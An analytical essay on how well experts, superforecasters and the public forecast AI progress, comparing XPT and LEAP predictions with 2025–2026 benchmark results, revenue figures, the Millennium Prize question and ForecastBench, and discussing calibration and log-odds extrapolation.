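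The concerned participants reasoned from what tends to happen when a more intelligent species arrives. Humans, for example, drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, often without intending to. The concerned participants saw no reason why people would fare better if AI became much more capable than humans. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several steps if each step seemed sound. They considered the slow pace of past change weak evidence because the world has never contained anything more intelligent than humans.

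The extinction of large mammals is also a base rate, so describing this as a dispute between base rates and theory is a little unfair to the concerned side. The two groups disagreed about which past cases AI resembles. Forecasting tournaments can't easily settle that disagreement, because they rarely include events with so few precedents.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of the public debate about AGI, also traces the disagreement to beliefs about history and technological change more than to technical knowledge. It notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed". FRI didn't measure its participants' personalities, but it noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. Some early readers guessed that the concerned participants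 were more open to new experiences.

### Knowledge of AI and selection

Superforecasters' lack of familiarity with AI could explain part of the 2022 gap between their milestone forecasts and the experts'. The XPT ended just before ChatGPT came out, and superforecasters' forecasts for AGI have since risen a lot. This fits with them learning more about AI and catching up with the experts, but the pace of progress may also have surprised people who already knew the field.

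Unfamiliarity with the subject is a poor explanation for the gap on extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics, two of whom were domain experts, spent more than twice as long on it as the concerned participants, and their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. They could also summarise the other side's arguments, so if 80 hours can't replace years of work in a field, the knowledge they lacked must be hard to put into words.

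Selection may matter more. A sceptic could say that people who find the case for AI risk convincing go to work on it while others choose different careers, so the specialists would be worried even if the case were weak. A concerned expert could reply that people who study the problem carefully become worried because the evidence is good. Either process would produce a field full of worried specialists, so we can't use a survey of that field to distinguish between them.

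FRI deliberately chose people who disagreed for the adversarial collaboration, so the two groups' medians of 20% and 0.12% don't estimate how far apart AI experts and superforecasters are in general. LEAP recruited its experts more broadly and found much smaller gaps on milestones than the XPT did. But LEAP also began three years later, so we can't attribute the whole difference to recruitment. FRI could test the effect of recruitment more directly by comparing LEAP experts with and without ties to Effective Altruism on the same questions.

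Superforecasters are a selected group too. If short-run geopolitical questions usually resolve with little change, tournaments will favour people who expect little change. That expectation would help with many forecasts about adoption and the economy, but it would hurt on benchmarks where AI is improving rapidly.

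## How the forecasts compare with what happened

If forecasting tournaments favour people who expect little change, superforecasters should do worst on whatever changes fastest. The first AI questions to resolve are consistent with this. Since then, AI has passed several levels that forecasters predicted for the end of 2026 and some they predicted for 2030. The wider economy has developed roughly as most of them expected.

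### The XPT's short-run questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, four of which concerned what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to the result that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
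| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters had, but they were badly surprised too. On the Olympiad, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. The four results aren't independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them.

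Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most accurate group of participants and the least accurate differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which helps explain how they could do better on AI without doing better overall. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32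 million and experts 0.60 million.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules: assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. FRI points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A rule of no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, so this result mostly reflects the other questions.

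FRI also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, hoping to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. The correlations were all close to zero, so the experts' better record on benchmarks doesn't show that they were right to worry more about extinction.

### AI benchmarks in LEAP

LEAP's questions mostly resolve in 2026, 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few have formally closed, but many of the underlying numbers are already known. The fullest comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a writer on AI, joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, so his own forecasts were among those he scored. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which gives him some stake in the finding that others were too cautious.

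| Measure | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Public: 50% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5. Public: 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
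| AI-assisted share of US work hours, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts missed most clearly on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems resemble ones that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. By September 2026, AI had passed the experts' median forecast for 2030, more than four years early. Murphy and colleagues call a score of 90% saturation, and only 23% of experts had a central forecast that high for 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most and predicted 97% for 2030, but he predicted only 32% for the end of 2026.

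A different group forecast the same benchmark accurately over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 in an online survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

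Todd thinks he went wrong for two reasons. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated small gains at low benchmark scores. On the curve that scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

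The odds of success make this easier to see. If AI solves a share *p* of the problems, the odds are

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

In late 2024, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, or odds of about 0.02. A year later it was 40.7%, and the odds had risen about 34-fold to about 0.69. Another rise by the same factor would give odds of about 23, or a score of 96%, by the end of 2026, which is very close to what happened.

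But the method is less reliable than this makes it look, because the forecast depends heavily on whether the starting point comes just before or just after a single model. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while people were still filling in the AI Digest survey. Someone who started from 24% would have found that the odds only doubled during 2025, and would have predicted about 60% for the end of 2026.

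On LiveCodeBench Pro, GPT-5.2 matched the median expert's forecast for 2030 soon after LEAP's fourth survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will now resolve at 33% or more. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, above the 23% he had forecast for the end of 2026.

These percentages are based on only 15 problems, according to a reader of FRI's summary, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When LEAP asked the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to two problems. A model with a true success rate of one in three would often solve anywhere from three to seven problems by chance. The benchmark is therefore a crude measure, but the forecast was still much too low.

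METR's time horizon has risen almost as fast. The result for the Mythos preview came out before LEAP's eighth survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it passed the public's median year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two medians. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

People who follow the field closely have had the same trouble over even shorter periods. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, the mid-January forecast of the year's time horizon at 50% success already looked clearly too low by early March.

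### AI at work and company revenue

AI use at work also exceeded the forecasts, but this is weaker evidence that forecasters underestimated it, because the starting value they were given has since been revised upward. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI was assisting with about 2% of US work hours, a figure from a working paper by Bick and colleagues. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025. A later version of the paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%, as the starting value.

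By the revised estimate, AI use had reached the forecast level before anyone made the forecast, so the panelists' estimate of the level was too low. They expected use to double, but if the 5.7% that Todd reports for the end of 2025 is comparable with the revised figure, it grew by only about 40% in a little over a year.

The experts' median forecast for AI's share of work hours in 2030 was 18%, and the public's was 10%. The experts' forecast looks reasonable so far. To rise from 5.7% to 18% in five years, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year, somewhat slower than it seems to have grown in 2025.

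Nearly everyone underestimated AI companies' annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026 about five months early. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

The AI Digest's forecasters made a similar mistake a year earlier. They predicted that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many of them reasoned that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains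 only a small part of the error.

Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he says it is the only one of his forecasts that might turn out to be too optimistic.

### The Millennium Prize question

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP reported that the three groups gave broadly similar answers and that the experts disagreed widely among themselves.

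| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. They also thought mathematics suited AI because a proof can be checked. People with low forecasts cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. One mathematician on the panel wrote that AI at the time could apply known techniques but didn't seem capable of creative mathematics "at all".

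About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and work that needs a new idea.

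In October 2026, First Proof tested five AI systems on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and 30 expert reviewers graded the anonymised answers. The best system solved nine problems, and every problem was solved by at least one system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any extra software, solved seven for a total of $36. The answers were often poorly written, and the reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

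None of this settles LEAP's question, which resolves as "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. In the second case, a majority of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original and important and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. Without such reports by the deadline, the question resolves as "no".

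Many panelists thought the institute's two-year wait after publication made 2027 nearly impossible. In the one case so far, the wait was more than seven years. Todd notes that nobody has formally validated the Navier–Stokes solution yet, and that this could take several years. LEAP's wording leaves some room for doubt because the question requires a credible report that a solution exists, not the prize itself. The institute could acknowledge a solution before it pays anyone. If it has said nothing by the end of 2027, the question will resolve as "no" even if the 2026 solution is correct.

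In that case, the median expert's 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. But an expert who foresaw the proof and knew the rules would have given much the same answer as one who thought AI couldn't do creative mathematics, so the score for 2027 will be very weak evidence of who understood AI's abilities.

The forecasts for later dates are more informative. If an expert allowed two years between publication and recognition, her 20% for the end of 2030 would mean a 20% chance that a proof appears by the end of 2028, and her 60% for 2040 would mean a 60% chance by the end of 2038. The proof appeared in 2026. A two-year wait can't explain forecasts that low, so the typical expert did expect AI to take much longer.

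AI researchers outside LEAP were further off. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI's solution appeared less than two years after the survey. Linear interpolation between LEAP experts' forecasts for 2030 and 2040 gives a 50% chance by about 2037 or 2038, some 16 years earlier than the survey's median. Part of that gap may come from the wording, because LEAP also counted solutions in which AI gave substantial help.

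Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, with predicting something like this in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### When AI would match superforecasters

In LEAP's fifth wave, panelists predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Opinions outside the panel differed even more. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future*, from October 2025, contrasts the forecaster Nate Silver, who expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it in one or two.

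FRI published the results in February 2026. Good Judgment rejected the word "bullish" and objected that FRI's summary left out what many superforecasters thought an AI victory would mean. The superforecasters had set their score in a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems were answering different questions, so FRI has to adjust for difficulty to compare them. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where it helps to look up a lot of numbers. FRI also tests new systems every two weeks, so one of them might eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck. A superforecaster could therefore predict an early date for an AI victory and, without contradiction, think it wouldn't mean much.

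AI systems reached or nearly reached parity with superforecasters within months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the evidence of parity is weaker for them. A real difference can also go undetected in a small sample.

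FRI generates some of ForecastBench's questions automatically from data such as share prices, and takes the rest from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In May, AI matched superforecasters on the data questions. In July, Cassi's system ranked above them on the market questions. FRI considers these a better test because they often require judgement about one-off events.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that reading. The superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, could just as well have been data questions. AI systems could also see the market's price. FRI had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it was doing little more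 than copying them.

*The Copier Line* tests how much this matters. Of the ForecastBench entrants with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. About 26 of the 527 tests would look significant by luck at the usual 5% threshold, and after a correction for this, no entrant reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This weakens FRI's claim about AI's judgement, but it also means superforecasters hadn't shown much advantage over the market on these questions.

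Metaculus has its professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same new questions, so the comparison doesn't rely on an old human score. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the best bots' average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals won.

| Tournament | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
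| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

As late as mid-2025 the bots were falling further behind the professionals, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have missed the change. By summer 2026 the gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. The professionals still had a slight edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. They aren't necessarily superforecasters, and the questions all resolve quickly, but these results are better evidence than ForecastBench that AI has caught up with very good human forecasters.

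In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that sells AI forecasts, wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says the two are now close and notes that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. By November, Alexander was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, though how well it does on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts, remains to be tested.

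Cowen's forecast of one to two years was about right, and Silver's of 10 to 15 years was far too long. The superforecasters came closest of LEAP's three groups. Their forecast of 2028 could still prove roughly correct on a strict reading, which wouldn't count a tie on ForecastBench as a win. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should give a fairer comparison.

### Accurate forecasts, and some that were too fast

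Forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on growth or employment by now. Todd, who also expected none this early, says there have been none. This doesn't favour any group of forecasters, because almost everyone predicted it. It also doesn't test forecasts of large effects later, because someone who expects AI to replace half of all office workers in the 2030s would also have expected little to show in the statistics for 2026.

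The AI Digest's survey has a wider mix of hits and misses. These are its median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |

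The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that AI companies train their models specifically to do well on it, and others that scores climb quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound, and it can't fully explain why scores didn't reach 90%. On Cybench, some forecasters thought companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their models look dangerous, which seems to have made their forecasts too low.

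The same people were less accurate about AI's effects outside benchmarks. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Their average Brier score on these three forecasts was 0.26, no better than if they had answered 50% each time.

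Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate over the year as those who expected this to happen later.

### Which group came closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. He also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. For three of his own LEAP forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, while two others were much too slow.

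His ranking of experts above superforecasters fits the XPT, where the gap on AI questions was large, but it fits LEAP's more recent waves less well. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than experts did, and they gave the earliest date for AI beating their own score on ForecastBench. Their median for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was also slightly higher than the experts'. On those questions, faster progress has so far made the superforecasters' forecasts look more accurate than the experts'.

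Company leaders have been right about the direction of AI progress, but the deadlines for their boldest predictions haven't arrived. AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it still can't drive a car everywhere a person can. Dario Amodei's deadline for AI that outperforms almost all humans at almost everything is a year away.

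## What the results show about calibration

The XPT's four resolved AI results make both groups look badly calibrated. Adding up each group's probabilities gives an expected total of about one result for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters, but all four happened. This is much weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent surprises would be.

### Four surprises or one

The mean Brier score on the four results was 0.58 for experts and 0.82 for superforecasters, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

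Each group's forecasts also imply a probability for all four results together. If the results were independent, this would be the product of their individual probabilities. For experts, 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 is about 0.2%. For superforecasters, the product is about 0.003%. The results would then be 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

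Suppose that the pace of progress in language models alone determined all four outcomes. Progress fast enough for a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad would also have been fast enough for the three benchmark scores, so the probability of all four would equal the probability of the medal.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, if independent | 0.2% | 0.003% | 65 to 1 |
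| All four, if one fact decided them | 8.6% | 2.3% | under 4 to 1 |

A consistent forecaster can't give all the outcomes together a higher probability than the least likely one, so the experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3% are upper limits. The ratio of these figures is below 4 to 1, which favours the experts only about as much as one moderately informative observation would.

The truth is probably between these extremes, though the XPT didn't ask how forecasters thought the results were linked. The comparison assumes that both groups saw the same links. If the experts had thought the four results were independent and the superforecasters had thought one fact would decide all four, the superforecasters would have given the set 11 times the experts' probability.

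The calculation also treats every result as a yes-or-no event. That is right for the gold medal, but the benchmark results are scores. If the Forecasting Research Institute's figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, the threshold was set after the result was known. A calibrated forecaster would give such a threshold 50% on average, not 100%, because the true score is equally likely to fall at any percentile of her distribution. Someone who was certain AI would get every question right would have a perfect Brier score of zero, even if the true score was far lower.

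By this measure, the experts did reasonably well on the benchmarks. The three scores fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, and at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters'. All three were therefore in the top quarter of the superforecasters' forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, that would happen only 1.6% of the time if the scores were independent, but up to 25% of the time if they moved together.

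### When low estimates are evidence of bias

The experts' 8.6% forecast for the gold medal doesn't prove that they were miscalibrated, because about one in 12 events with that probability should happen. Among 12 unrelated events with an 8.6% chance each, there is about a 66% chance that at least one happens, and the XPT had 172 questions. People then write about the unlikely event that happened and forget the others.

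Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, performance on MATH and similar benchmarks was far into the upper tail of what forecasters expected. Forecasters on the site Hypermind, whom Sarma and colleagues call superforecasters, underestimated performance the most. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

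In November 2026, Alexander called AI a "forecasting anomaly" because top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. He adds that some experts don't think this pattern needs explaining. They are partly right, because all of these misses come from one technology during one long run of fast progress. Five years of misses are therefore more informative than one, but less informative than five independent tests would be.

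### Questions that resolve early

Fast progress also settles some questions sooner, which can make forecasts look too slow when only settled questions are scored. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If she is perfectly calibrated, about ten will have happened by the end of 2026. All ten will have come before her median date, and none of the other 90 can yet count as late, so scoring only the settled questions would make her forecasts look far too slow. The right test is whether about ten milestones have happened by then. If 30 had, that would suggest she underestimated the pace of progress.

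LEAP's question about LiveCodeBench Pro asks for the best score so far, so forecasts that are too low can be proven wrong sooner than forecasts that are too high. Once a model had scored 33%, the question could not resolve any lower, and forecasts below 33% were already wrong. A forecast of 90% for 2030 can't be shown to be too high until 2030. Similarly, the XPT's Olympiad question asked participants to forecast the year of AI's first gold medal, so a win settled the question, while another year without one would have left it open.

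Older forecasts raise a similar difficulty. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 111 questions on AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, and the results might have been different if the other 42 had too.

The bias disappears when every question closes on a fixed date, whatever happens. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 nearly met this condition, though one question was dropped because OpenAI removed persuasion from its official risk categories. The survey's forecasts were too low on some questions, too high on others and almost exactly right on two. Many of the forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI, so these results don't show that LEAP's panel is unbiased. But they suggest that part of the one-sided record elsewhere comes from which questions have been settled.

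### How often the ranges contained the answer

Ranges are a better test of calibration in LEAP than a handful of unlikely events. In the fourth wave, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the value per employee of top AI companies in 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. If forecasts are well calibrated, half of all outcomes should fall inside ranges like this one, so every question provides useful evidence, even when nothing dramatic happens.

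The direction of the misses shows whether forecasts are biased. After 40 unrelated questions resolve, a calibrated forecaster should find about 20 outcomes inside her 50% ranges, ten below and ten above. If she finds 15 inside, five below and 20 above, her forecasts are too low. If she finds ten inside and 15 on each side, her ranges are too narrow but not biased in either direction. Even 40 questions are only a rough test, since a calibrated forecaster could easily find anywhere from 14 to 26 outcomes inside her ranges.

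The AI Digest's survey let people add an 80% range to each forecast. Epoch AI reports how many of these ranges contained the result:

| Question | Ranges given | Contained the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |
| AI companies' revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

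Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly what they should. For public concern and revenue together, the figure was 65%, so people were overconfident about AI's effects outside the laboratory. (Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, and the figure in the table may predate this.)

Only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The 906 ranges were also checked against only seven results, so they are far from 906 independent tests. For example, if everyone had given the same range for revenue, either all 111 ranges would have contained the answer or none would have.

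Todd's record on LEAP is a much smaller sample. Three of the five outcomes fell within his ranges, though at least one of those questions was still open when he counted it. If his ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as is usual on LEAP, three in five is about what a calibrated forecaster would expect. He predicted slower progress than occurred in both misses, but two misses would both be in that direction a quarter of the time by chance.

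Wide ranges make it easy to be well calibrated. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that only one outcome fell outside their 90% ranges. That is good calibration, but a range that covers several decades is little use for planning. More recently, Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as how many theorems AI would prove. These ranges can also be checked against the outcomes.

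### Progress on an S-curve

One cause of low forecasts is that people extend benchmark scores in a straight line, when scores often follow an S-curve. A benchmark usually has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. As models improve steadily, the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once only the hardest problems remain.

To straighten the curve, forecasters can convert a score *p* into log-odds:

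log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, the two rises that Todd compared, from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20%, measure 0.71 and 0.81.

Suppose a benchmark score rose from 2% to 4% in the past six months. A straight-line forecast adds two percentage points every six months. The log-odds method adds 0.71 to the log-odds of the score every six months, then converts the result back to a percentage.

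| Years from now | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% |
| 2 | 12% | 42% |
| 3 | 16% | 75% |
| 4 | 20% | 93% |

On the same scale, LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath was too slow. The score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, and the median expert had predicted 75% by 2030, a rise of 1.5 in log-odds over five years. The score rose by about 0.8 during 2025 alone, from the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 in late 2024, and by another 3.1 between then and September 2026.

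The method is very sensitive to its starting point, as o3's sudden jump on FrontierMath showed. Epoch AI's own test put o3's score closer to 18.7% than 24%, and using the lower score raises the log-odds forecast for the end of 2026 from about 60% to 67%. People in the AI Digest's survey were also sensitive to the starting point. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among those who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. Their overall median of 40% was accurate partly by luck, because the two errors cancelled out.

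The method also assumes that scores can reach 100%. Epoch AI thinks 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are probably flawed, and all the models it has run have together solved only 87% of the benchmark. If the real ceiling is *c*, a forecaster should use ln(*p* / (*c* − *p*)) instead. Some people in the survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum.

### From benchmarks to scenarios

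FRI hopes to find the panelists who were most accurate on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. This is worth doing, but it depends on accuracy on those questions carrying over to the other topics. When one technology beats expectations on every benchmark, the most optimistic forecasters will be the most accurate, whether they understood the technology or just liked it.

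In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews argues for giving much more weight to the community that was worrying about AI over a decade ago. He cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 he calls very accurate. They ranked 3rd and 14th of the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey, and Matthews already trusted their judgement, so he didn't pick them only in hindsight. But people in that survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so expecting AI to arrive soon evidently doesn't explain the pair's accuracy.

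Predicting technology correctly may not help much with predicting its consequences. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and roughly how much computing the largest training run of 2024 would use. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. In that scenario, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but in reality they still compete with one another. Nardo argues that trend lines cannot be used to predict such things as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI.

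LEAP's scenarios avoid some of this because forecasters had to ignore regulation and adoption. The software clauses are close to what benchmarks measure, so accuracy in forecasting benchmarks should help with those clauses. It should help less with the clauses about plumbing robots and prize-winning novels, and even less with predicting how panelists will weigh the clauses against each other when they vote.

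The vote will also be a single result. If 60% of the panel chooses "rapid" in December 2030, forecasters who predicted a high share will score well, but one vote can't show whether their probabilities are calibrated. The XPT's next questions, including ones on employment and software's share of the US economy, will provide more evidence when they resolve in 2030. FRI plans to use them to check whether accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over five to eight.

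### Whether to correct the panels' forecasts

A reader who thinks the panels are too cautious could multiply their odds. In February 2026, LEAP's median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Doubling those odds gives a 33% chance, and quadrupling them gives 50%.

We can't use the XPT's four AI results to choose a correction factor, because a larger factor always fits them better. All four events happened, so the best forecast in hindsight is 100% for each. To tell how much correction is too much, we would need a good number of milestones that failed to arrive on time.

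The best argument for correcting the forecasts upward is that they remained too low after forecasters knew about their earlier misses. By the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists had seen AI pass several of their forecasts. Yet by May, one model had nearly reached the time horizons that the experts and superforecasters still predicted for the end of the year. The S-curve is also a reason to expect forecasts to be too low on new benchmarks where AI scores only a few per cent.

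However, forecasters learn from their mistakes, and adjusting a forecast that the forecaster has already corrected counts the same evidence twice. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025. The reaction to o3 shows that people can also overcorrect. Applying a general rule that technology moves faster than forecasters expect would have made the XPT's climate forecasts worse, since both groups were already too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. It would also have worsened LEAP's forecasts that AI would have little effect on growth and jobs by now, which have been accurate so far.

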